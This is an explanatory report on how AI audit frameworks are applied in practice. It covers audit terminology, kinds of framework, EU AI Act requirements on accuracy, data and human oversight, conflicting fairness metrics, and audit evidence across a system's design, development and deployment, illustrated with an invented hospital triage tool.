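# Auditing AI systems in practice: why audit frameworks are hard to apply, and how people can check AI outputs

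## What an AI audit is and what a framework supplies

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. Companies audit their own systems, regulators audit companies, and consultancies and start-ups sell audits as a service. An audit framework is a document or method that sets out what an audit should cover and how to do it. People applying a framework often cannot tell from it which test to run, what result counts as a pass or how much evidence is enough.

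Suppose a company that sells CV-screening software has to show that the software is "fair" and "accurate". The company's engineer has the model, a database of past applications and several ways of measuring accuracy, but the framework that sets the requirement mentions none of these measures. The compliance officer therefore cannot say which one would satisfy the framework, and the engineer cannot say what score would be high enough.

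The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, met companies in roughly this position when it audited providers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that providers tended to set their own minimum accuracy targets. One had run no planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct, and that the same standard would usually fall short of the law if a tool made decisions with no human involved. How accurate a tool had to be therefore depended on how customers used it, which the engineer may not know.

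To test for fairness, many providers used the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If 30 of every 100 men get through the screen, at least 24 of every 100 women must too. But several providers had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. These providers therefore could not reliably tell whether they met the rule.

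### Criteria, evidence and findings

The vocabulary of auditing is older than AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines several of its terms. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares evidence. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to a criterion and can be verified. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach findings of conformity or nonconformity, then considers all the findings in light of the audit's objectives to reach a conclusion. The auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited.

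For the CV screener, the four-fifths rule could serve as a criterion. The evidence might be a year's log of screening decisions, matched to applicants' self-reported gender. If women passed the screening at 77% of the men's rate, the finding is nonconformity. An engineer's recollection that "we checked this in spring" becomes evidence only if the auditor can confirm it.

Most of the difficulty comes from the criterion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires that a criterion let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. "The system shall be fair" does not meet this requirement. A criterion that names the groups, the period, the source of the demographic data and the minimum ratio comes much closer. Operationalising a requirement means turning it into a measurement, a pass mark and a list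 of evidence in this way.

A criterion needs to be more than unambiguous. Lam and colleagues also cite an international standard for non-financial assurance work, which says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a company has a dated fairness policy, but an applicant learns very little from the result about how the software will treat her.

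### Planning, performing, reporting

AI auditors have largely borrowed their procedure from finance. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, report interviews from 2022 with 34 people who audit AI, spread over 23 organisations and seven countries. Their work followed the three phases of a financial audit: planning, performing and reporting. (A six-step method for internal audits by Raji and colleagues, from 2020, fits into the same three.)

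In planning, the auditor learns how the auditee and its system work, makes a first assessment of the risks and settles the scope. The auditor should finish this phase with a defined system, a set of criteria and a list of evidence to ask for. In performing, the auditor collects that evidence, checks it, compares it with the criteria and produces findings, each tied to its evidence. In reporting, the auditor draws a conclusion from the findings and usually makes some recommendations, so that a board, a customer or a regulator can act on them.

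Lam and colleagues divide the middle phase into steps. The auditee submits documents, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on each criterion. The auditor then tests whether the documents are true, for instance by watching staff re-run the bias calculation or by reading communication logs, before settling on a final opinion. Auditors could instead run the tests themselves. That guards better against rubber-stamping, but it costs more when a company has hundreds of algorithms, and it leaves auditors judging the rigour of their own work. Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors check the auditee's tests. They work for a firm that sells such audits, so they know the practice but also have a stake in it.

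Mistakes in planning carry through to the end. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages, with recruiters mostly contacting those on the first page. If the plan defines "selected" as "scored above the cut-off", the tester will compute selection rates for the wrong event, and the report will present them with unwarranted precision. Schiff and colleagues found a separate problem in the last phase: auditors wrote their reports almost entirely for readers inside the audited company.

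### Who audits, and what else goes by the name

Auditors differ in how closely they are tied to the company they audit, and the labels for these relationships conflict. Suppose the CV company hires a consultancy to audit its model.

- For ISO, an audit on a company's own behalf is a first-party audit, whoever carries it out. Customers who audit their suppliers are second parties, and certification bodies and regulators are third parties.
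- Schiff and colleagues class the outside auditors they interviewed, many of them consultants, as mainly second-party.
- *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) has "external auditor" for the consultancy and keeps "third-party" for people the auditee has not hired, journalists among them.
- *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits at all.
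- In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a different team inside the same company is already a second party.

From here on, a first-party audit is one done by the organisation itself, a second-party audit is done by a firm working for it, and a third-party audit is done by an independent outsider. Being paid by the organisation does not by itself make an auditor second-party, since companies pay their financial auditors too. Lam and colleagues count a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. This seems sensible, although people will disagree about what counts as rigorous.

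"Assurance" is used even less consistently than "audit". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish it from auditing in three ways. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults. Assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of this. According to *Pragmatic auditing*, ISO's convention is nearly the opposite, with "audit" used for examining processes and "evaluation" for examining a product. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced models, assurance means the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, and it comes in levels.

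This report uses "assurance" roughly as Kim and colleagues do, to mean evaluating both the process and the results of a system throughout its life. An audit is a single examination of the process, the results or both.

An impact assessment is a search for possible harms. For the CV screener, it might reveal a risk to applicants with career gaps or to people whose names the software parses badly. Lam and colleagues distinguish impact assessments, which produce an open-ended list of risks, from audits, which must end in a determination such as pass or fail. The two often overlap in practice because planning an audit normally includes a risk assessment.

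A benchmark evaluation measures a model on a fixed set of tasks. A score of 91% on a set of labelled CVs, for example, can be good evidence, but it becomes an audit finding only once somebody has stated what score the system needed and why those CVs resemble the ones real applicants send.

### Five kinds of framework

An auditor can take criteria from many sources. ISO lists standards, laws, contractual obligations and an organisation's own policies. A company's own promises are a poor basis for an audit if used alone, because the company can promise very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system". This creates demand for outside frameworks, which fall into about five kinds and differ in how much work they leave to the user.

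**Statements of principle** leave nearly all of the work to the person applying them. The UK government's 2023 policy paper on AI regulation, which the ICO summarises, rests on five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The compliance officer learns from these that fairness matters, but she still has to decide what it means for a CV screener, how to measure it, and what to do when it conflicts with another principle.

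**Risk frameworks** organise the work of finding and handling risks. The best-known is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary document built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It gives a team a method for identifying what could go wrong with the screener and who should deal with it. The team still has to choose the metrics and decide how much risk it will tolerate, which amounts to setting the pass mark. Kim and colleagues class the framework as guidance mainly for an organisation's internal use, so an outside auditor who wants criteria has to write them.

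**Management-system standards** concern the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. Auditors can certify a company against it, which makes it firmer than a risk framework. But the company sets many of the objectives, and a certificate shows that it has a working process for meeting them, not that this screener is accurate enough for this job.

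**Laws** add an obligation and a penalty. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and permits it only under strict obligations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists duties on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and information for users. The company must carry out these duties, but it still has to decide much of how to do so. For example, Verma and colleagues note that the Act contains no specific techniques for achieving explainability.

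**Checklists** are the most concrete. The ICO (2024) published key questions for organisations that want to buy AI recruitment tools, so that they can seek clear assurances from the vendor. The buyer must still judge whether the answers are good enough, because a reply such as "yes, we test for bias" establishes little.

More detail does not always improve a framework. Lam and colleagues warn that very broad requirements make an audit ineffective, while very narrow ones reduce it to a checklist and the harm the law was meant to prevent continues elsewhere. A framework for every kind of AI system has to be fairly general, which leaves the specific decisions to the people applying it.

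### Why financial audits are more uniform

Like AI auditors, financial auditors must apply a general demand ("the accounts must be fairly presented") to a particular company, but they have more to help them do it.

Financial auditors have agreed accounting rules. A company prepares its statements under a detailed code such as the International Financial Reporting Standards, so the criteria exist before the audit begins. Separate auditing standards govern how to collect evidence and how to assess the risk that a statement is materially wrong. AI auditors lack a settled version of either. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares financial statements to system cards, which are developers' own descriptions of a model and its risks and may be the nearest equivalent. But no common code governs what a system card must contain, and fairness can't be added up in a single unit the way financial amounts can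 be added up in euros.

Financial auditors also go through standard training and accreditation, while Lam and colleagues describe AI auditing as an occupation that people learn largely on the job. Financial audits end in one of four standard opinions: the statements are fair, fair with stated exceptions, or not fair, or the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. An investor knows what each one means. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent. Lam and colleagues point to a partial exception in the EU's rules for audits of large online platforms, which prescribe the outcomes "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

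Financial audits follow uniform procedures but are still not fully reliable. Auditors have to use judgement, and they have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Reforms have since reduced such conflicts of interest, but US inspectors still criticise audit firms for box-checking that can miss systemic problems. The public also tends to read a clean opinion as a guarantee that there is no fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

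## How a written requirement becomes a test

A requirement in a law or framework names a property, such as accuracy. To test a system against it, someone has to choose a metric, a passing score and test data, and decide which records would prove the result and what to conclude from them. Where the requirement leaves one of these decisions open, two careful teams can decide differently.

The EU's AI Act is a good place to see this, because it is binding law and its key phrases are short. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 10 covers data, and Article 14 covers human oversight. All three concern high-risk systems and will start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. For accuracy, the chain looks like this:

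| Link | Wording of the Act | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "High-risk AI systems shall be designed..." | Whether this system is high-risk, and whose duty it is |
| Property | "accuracy" | Which mistakes count |
| Metric | "relevant accuracy metrics" | Which metrics are relevant |
| Threshold | "appropriate level" | The number |
| Test data | "sufficiently representative" | Of whom, and how closely |
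| Evidence | Accuracy declared in the instructions for use | Which records prove the declared figure |
| Verdict | The system complies or it does not | What to conclude when the metrics disagree |

### Whether the rule applies, and to whom

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Or it may be a safety component of a product that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices, and that needs an outside conformity assessment.

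Providers had trouble telling what a safety component was. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and conceded in the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that the original definition "does not provide the necessary clarity". The new text excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, where safety is not at stake, but still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a vendor builds patient-sorting software into a medical device and describes it as queue management. The exclusion seems to apply, but the software is a safety component if a wrong ordering could leave a very sick patient waiting, and somebody still has to judge whether it could.

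The provider makes that judgement first. It may also conclude that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. It must then document this assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover thresholds, the role of human oversight and interconnected systems in detail, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

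It can also be unclear who must meet a requirement. Article 15 describes how high-risk systems must be built but doesn't say who is responsible, and Article 16 assigns that duty to the provider. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists both providers and deployers.

A company that turns another's AI system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider, in place of the original provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If it did, the new provider could have to prove the accuracy of a model that it has little means of examining.

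### Choosing a metric and a threshold

*Article 15*, as worded on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Article 15 contains no metric or number.

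Engineers usually use "accuracy" to mean one metric, the share of all cases that a system gets right. Article 15 refers to accuracy metrics in the plural, which suggests a broader property, such as making few of the mistakes that matter. The choice between these meanings can determine whether a system passes an audit, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage tool to flag urgent cases. A test on 1,000 cases, 100 of them urgent, gives these results:

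| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The tool sorts 60 urgent cases and 880 others correctly, so its accuracy is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. But it finds only 60% of the urgent cases, a figure that engineers call recall. The tool passes if the compliance officer reads "appropriate accuracy" as "at least 90% of cases sorted correctly", but fails badly if a doctor reads it as "at least 90% of urgent cases found". Both readings are reasonable, but the compliance officer's looks weaker because a tool that never flagged anybody would score exactly 90% and pass too.

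A vendor could also report other metrics. Of the 80 cases that the tool flags, 60 are urgent, so its precision is 75%. It raises false alarms on only 2.2% of the non-urgent cases. A vendor free to choose the metric can truthfully print "94% accurate" in the instructions and leave out the 40 urgent patients the tool misses.

Even after people agree on the metric, they still have to choose a threshold. Many such tools give each case a score and flag those above the threshold, which the engineer can lower. Suppose that lowering it makes the tool find 90 of the 100 urgent cases and raise 150 false alarms. Recall rises to 90% and accuracy falls to 84%, so the tool now passes the doctor's test but fails the compliance officer's.

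The lower cut-off means 30 fewer missed patients and 130 more false alarms. It is an improvement if missing an urgent case is more than about 4.3 times as bad as raising a false alarm (130 divided by 30). The engineer can calculate this ratio from the test results, but whether a missed case is that much worse depends on what happens to the patients, how busy the staff are, and how much weight one thinks serious harm to a few people should have compared with small delays for many.

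Robustness and cybersecurity are hard even to define. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research, interprets both as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. This phrase sets no limit on testing, because a tester can always think of another fault to try, such as a missing field or a badly scanned form.

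### Choosing the test data

A score also depends on the cases in the test. If the triage tool in its original form, with 60% recall and false alarms on 2.2% of non-urgent cases, is moved to a clinic where only 20 cases in 1,000 are urgent, it finds 12 of the 20 and raises about 22 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to 97%, although it is no better at finding urgent cases. Only about one flag in three is correct, down from three in four. A vendor could therefore improve its declared accuracy by testing in clinics where a smaller share of cases is urgent.

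Article 10 guards against some of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train and test a system must suit the system's intended purpose and be "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", and take account of the setting where the system will be used, so cases from quiet clinics would not be suitable for a system used in a busy emergency department. People must still judge how closely the data need to match that setting.

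The number of cases also matters. The 60% recall was measured on only 100 urgent cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. If the hospital had set a threshold of 65%, this test could not show whether the tool met it.

Someone also has to decide which cases were urgent. A nurse's judgement on arrival sometimes conflicts with the patient's condition a day later, and the tool's recall depends on which one the tester treats as correct.

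Paraphrases of Article 10 tend to be stricter than the article itself. The Commission's own summary, which it marks as not legally binding, describes the data as "free of errors" and leaves out the article's qualification. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance*, a guide for engineers, says the data must be "free from bias". Article 10 requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. An engineer who worked from either paraphrase would be testing for something the law does not require and few real data sets could satisfy. The appliedAI Institute also notes that Article 10 lists some data governance practices but does not define the term comprehensively.

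Looking for bias requires data about the groups concerned. Several of the recruitment firms that the ICO audited had only guessed this data. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process real data on sensitive characteristics to look for bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

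### Evidence and verdict

Fraunhofer FOKUS sorts the evidence for Article 15 into two lists. The first has yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, completed robustness and security tests, and set up an alert for drops in performance. The second has items that require judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios.

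The triage vendor could tick every yes-or-no item, because it has documented an error rate and may have a good alert. The auditor considers whether missing 40 in 100 urgent patients is acceptable only when working through the list that requires judgement. Yes-or-no items are quicker to audit and harder to dispute, so they may crowd out the more important questions.

Human oversight is even harder to show. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The system must reach the deployer in a form that lets its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

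An auditor could test for that awareness by looking for a warning in the manual, by checking for records that staff attended training, or by adding some wrong outputs to the queue and counting how many the staff catch. A hospital might do well on the first two tests and very badly on the third, and Article 14 does not specify which result counts.

Some of the evidence may also lie outside the audited company. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. If the vendor leaves the measures to the hospital, an audit of the vendor alone can show only that the vendor specified them.

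Article 14 has one much more definite rule. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. An auditor can check most of this from a log, but she still has to interpret what counts as the necessary competence, which both people must have.

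Finally, the auditor has to combine the results into a verdict. The triage tool passes on overall accuracy and fails on recall, and Article 15 contains no rule for weighing one against the other. A strict auditor might fail any system that misses a threshold she considers important. A more lenient one might accept the tool if its instructions warned that it misses four urgent cases in ten and doctors checked every case themselves. Since the same tool could pass one audit and fail the other, an auditor has to state the rule she used if she wants others to be able to follow her verdict.

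### Judging the process instead

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern how an organisation works, so the company chooses the metric and the threshold. If the triage vendor had set a target of 90% overall accuracy and properly recorded a result of 94%, it could pass that part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A good auditor might object that the risk assessment should have picked up the missed patients, but the standard contains no minimum recall for her to apply.

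An advantage of judging processes is that a company has to choose a threshold and write it down, so a doctor, customer or regulator can dispute it. This approach also suits organisations with many different systems, because no single set of metrics would work for all of them.

But process requirements also have open terms. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and calls for "regular tracking" without saying how often. Both examples come from *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which tried to count such gaps.

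### A line-by-line review of three frameworks

For that review, five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST framework, the ICO's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Working alone, each logged every recommendation that could compromise security if a company implemented it as written. They then compared their lists and dropped any item they could not agree on. They gave each remaining concern a root cause, a probability and a severity. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

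Four industry experts then reviewed a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns. A sampled concern passed if at least three of them accepted it as real or plausible.

The researchers counted 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Across the three documents, 60 concerns came from under-defined processes, 33 from ambiguous specifications, 31 from weak data protection and 12 from controls that nobody could enforce as written. About two-thirds of the concerns came from missing or unclear detail, which fits auditors' complaints about unclear rules. Examples include the ICO toolkit's call for "appropriate" technical measures against bias and ALTAI's undefined standard of "state-of-the-art" data protection.

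How much detail a requirement needs depends partly on who will read it. The experts rejected one of the ALTAI concerns because machine-learning specialists could implement the control safely without further instructions. Sometimes a requirement only needs to name evidence that an auditor can check. The researchers had judged the ICO toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but the experts replied that a company could document the consultation.

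The review has several limits. It looked for security gaps in documents that mostly had other purposes, as it acknowledges. It assumed that a company would follow each framework alone and to the letter, and there was no way to estimate how many concerns it had missed. The severity ratings rest on judgement. Longer documents also give reviewers more to object to, so the total number of concerns in each framework can't be used to rank them.

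The published figures are also inconsistent. One table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The paper gives the share of high-risk concerns for NIST as 69% in one place and 56% in another, while the counts in the text give 63%. It also describes this share as risks left "unaddressed", although the share measures only how serious the concerns were. The paper's composite scores are therefore best ignored. Its list of unclear passages is more useful, since anyone can look up the wording and judge it themselves.

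### What more detail can settle

Some of these gaps close as soon as someone with authority writes down an answer. "Regular tracking" might mean weekly or quarterly. Few people feel strongly about which, and once a framework specifies "monthly", the engineer can proceed.

More detail does not settle fairness in the same way, because the possible definitions conflict and people have good reasons for preferring different ones. Suppose, still as an invention, that the 1,000 triage cases come from two groups of patients:

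| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 525 | 475 |
| Urgent cases | 75 | 25 |
| Urgent cases found | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| False alarms among non-urgent cases | 10 of 450 (2.2%) | 10 of 450 (2.2%) |
| Share of all cases flagged | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 60% |

The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because it finds the same share of urgent cases in each group and raises false alarms equally often. It fails if fairness means equal selection rates, because it flags group B half as often as group A, and this impact ratio of 0.50 is far below the 0.80 threshold in the four-fifths rule. It also fails if a flag must be equally reliable for patients in both groups.

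Better engineering would not generally remove this conflict. Let *r* be the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of cases that are urgent. The share of cases flagged is *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the share of flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If two groups have the same *r* and *f* but a different *p*, the tool will flag them at different rates unless *r* equals *f*, which would make it no better than chance. Its flags will also be correct more often for one group than the other, unless it raises no false alarms or finds no urgent cases.

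A regulator can remove the ambiguity by choosing one definition, which gives the engineer a test to run. But the regulator has then also decided which inequalities to accept, and people who wanted another definition have no reason to change their minds. For triage, equal error rates seem clearly better than equal selection rates, because nobody benefits from flagging fewer patients in the group with more emergencies. The choice is less obvious in hiring, where the "right answers" in the test data may be past decisions by biased recruiters. A tool could match those decisions equally well for every group and still repeat the bias.

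### The case for open wording

Legislators often leave technical terms open on purpose. The European Ombudsman traces the practice in EU product law to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which legislation contains only the essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical detail.

One reason is that technology changes faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before AI chatbots were in wide use. If lawmakers had chosen a metric then for systems that sort cases into categories, it would be of little use for judging a system that drafts a discharge letter. The Act also has to cover very different uses. A recall of 90% might be too low for triage, and for a CV screener it would be hard even to say what the figure meant.

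Verma and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no technique for explainability, so people can interpret the term differently, but they can also build and test new ways of achieving it.

If no public body supplies the missing detail, the provider will, and the provider has an interest in the 94%. The July 2026 amendments are a small example of this problem. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale, so that providers could tailor the plans to their own organisations. But Parliament and the Council also recognised that providers needed clarity, so they told the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by September 2027.

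A law can be worded openly while the standards beneath it are precise, and the EU intends to have both. This creates difficulty when the standards are late. In the preamble to the amendments, legislators wrote that delays to standards and to national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also warned that without timely guidance, countries might interpret and apply the rules differently. This is fairly strong evidence that late standards cause difficulty, since it comes from the institutions that chose the open wording.

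Some objections would remain even if the standards were ready on time. A committee that sets a minimum recall or chooses a definition of fairness is making a value judgment, with less public attention than a parliament gets.

### Where the standards and deadlines stand

A European standard acquires legal force in stages. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it at the European Commission's request and submit it to their national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems developed in line with the standard are then legally presumed to comply with the law, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI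 Act*. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but then they have to show in their own way that they comply.

The first AI Act standard to complete this process is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force, following the citation, to 14 October. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and sets out a structure for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. Because it applies to every sector, it doesn't specify what recall is enough for a hospital supplier such as the triage vendor. It therefore changes less for the vendor than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims in announcing that it "changes everything".

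Standards closer to Article 15 are being developed. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC sent two drafts to the enquiry stage, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. The second covers cybersecurity and has a planned publication date in January 2027. Its stated aim is to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, which Article 15 lacks. A trustworthiness framework is also in development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

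To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a favourable enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version, so a first edition may be published with known objections unanswered.

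Late standards were also a main reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under the July 2026 amendments, the rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028. The new dates cover the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 10, 14 and 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026.

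Many systems will have longer than that. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the provider retrains its software every few months, somebody will have to decide when a change becomes significant.

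## Applying a framework at design, development and deployment

Once a requirement has a metric and a pass mark, someone has to apply it at a particular point in a system's life and record the result. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides that life into nine stages. Design covers two of them: deciding whether an AI system is worth having, and turning the need into a technical problem. Development covers data collection, data processing, modelling, testing and validation. Deployment covers putting the system to use and monitoring it. The questions to ask about the previous section's invented triage tool, which finds 60 of every 100 urgent patients, differ in each phase.

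### Design

Audit frameworks usually start with the system's purpose. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners. Its title is the US government's current term for AI. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may write down before deployment, including what the system should and should not do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person may have to step in.

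For the triage tool, a product manager and a doctor would supply these answers, and the proof would be a dated requirements document with a named owner. Such a document can easily be too vague. For example, "Helps staff prioritise patients" leaves out whether anybody still looks at the patients the tool doesn't flag. Those patients include 40 of every 100 urgent cases, so the tool's safety depends on whether somebody does.

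The hospital's leaders have to decide whether to use AI at all. Kuehnert and colleagues include in this stage the question of whether an AI component brings a net benefit over the status quo. Suppose nurses working alone find 75 of 100 urgent patients, and a tool that replaced their judgement would find only 60. If the nurses keep judging every case as carefully as before and the tool only adds flags, together they will find at least 75 and perhaps many more. The hospital has to measure the nurses' performance before the tool arrives, because an auditor can't recover that baseline once the nurses have seen the tool's flags.

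Designers and doctors must also choose what the tool should predict. The hospital's database doesn't record urgency, so they might use "went to intensive care within 24 hours" instead. But some patients avoid intensive care because they were treated quickly, and the tool would learn to classify such patients as not urgent. Testing the tool against the same definition would not reveal the problem. The useful record here is a short memo listing the targets the team considered and why it rejected all but one.

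### Development

The engineers who prepare the data have to show where the data came from. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recommend two kinds of document for this phase. A datasheet describes how a data set was collected, whether the collection had an ethical review and what the data set is suitable for. A model card describes a model's intended uses, its assumptions and its performance for different groups.

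A team that reuses an old data set also inherits earlier choices about sampling and labelling. The triage data, for instance, might leave out patients who went home before seeing a doctor, and after a few years nobody may remember this. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

The modellers are accountable for the type of model and the loss function, the formula that sets how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. If the loss function penalises a missed diagnosis and a false alarm equally, the modellers have made a value judgement that a doctor might reject. An auditor can find such decisions in a log of training runs that gives reasons for the main choices.

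Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks that the software works properly on varied inputs, from validation, which checks whether it performs well enough to deploy. The triage tool could pass every software test and still fail validation.

Validation results can also mislead when a team picks the best of many versions. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that would each find 60% of urgent patients in the long run, and test them all on the same 100 urgent cases. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 69% by luck. Real versions tend to make overlapping errors, so the effect is usually smaller. An auditor can judge how far to trust the best score only if the team recorded how many versions it tried, or if somebody tests that version on new cases.

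*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for recording the circumstances of a test. It covers whether the test included the full system or only some functions, what expertise and access the testers had, and whether they had enough time. A vendor might test the triage model on typed records when the hospital will feed it scanned forms. The score would then be accurate for the model but provide little evidence of how well the system will work in the hospital.

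Verma and colleagues explain that for some high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation. If the provider writes this documentation only at the end, the staff writing it may have to reconstruct their coworkers' reasons for their decisions from memory.

### Deployment

For the triage tool, a useful entry in the logs the Act requires would contain the time, the software version, the input, the output and what the nurse did next. The nurse's action may be in the hospital's records rather than the vendor's log, and without it an auditor cannot tell whether staff ever overrule the tool. The vendor and hospital therefore have to agree in advance who logs what. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) warns that logging everything is seldom feasible and can harm privacy, and suggests starting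 from the questions an auditor will need to answer.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework distinguishes two arrangements for human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The hospital's managers must choose between these arrangements and provide the staff. Rotas and records of overruled outputs are better evidence of oversight than a policy statement that "a clinician remains responsible".

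People also respond differently to the same output. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child abuse hotline in which senior call workers were more likely than others to refer cases for investigation. A model may therefore have equal error rates for two groups and still lead to unequal decisions, which a fairness test during development would not detect.

Monitoring tracks whether performance gets worse. Staff can easily count false alarms because they examine the flagged patients, but missed patients are harder to find. In the earlier example, the tool left 920 patients unflagged, 40 of them urgent, so a random check of 100 unflagged patients would find only about four urgent ones. To tell whether recall has fallen, a hospital needs a much larger sample or a way to learn which patients came back sicker.

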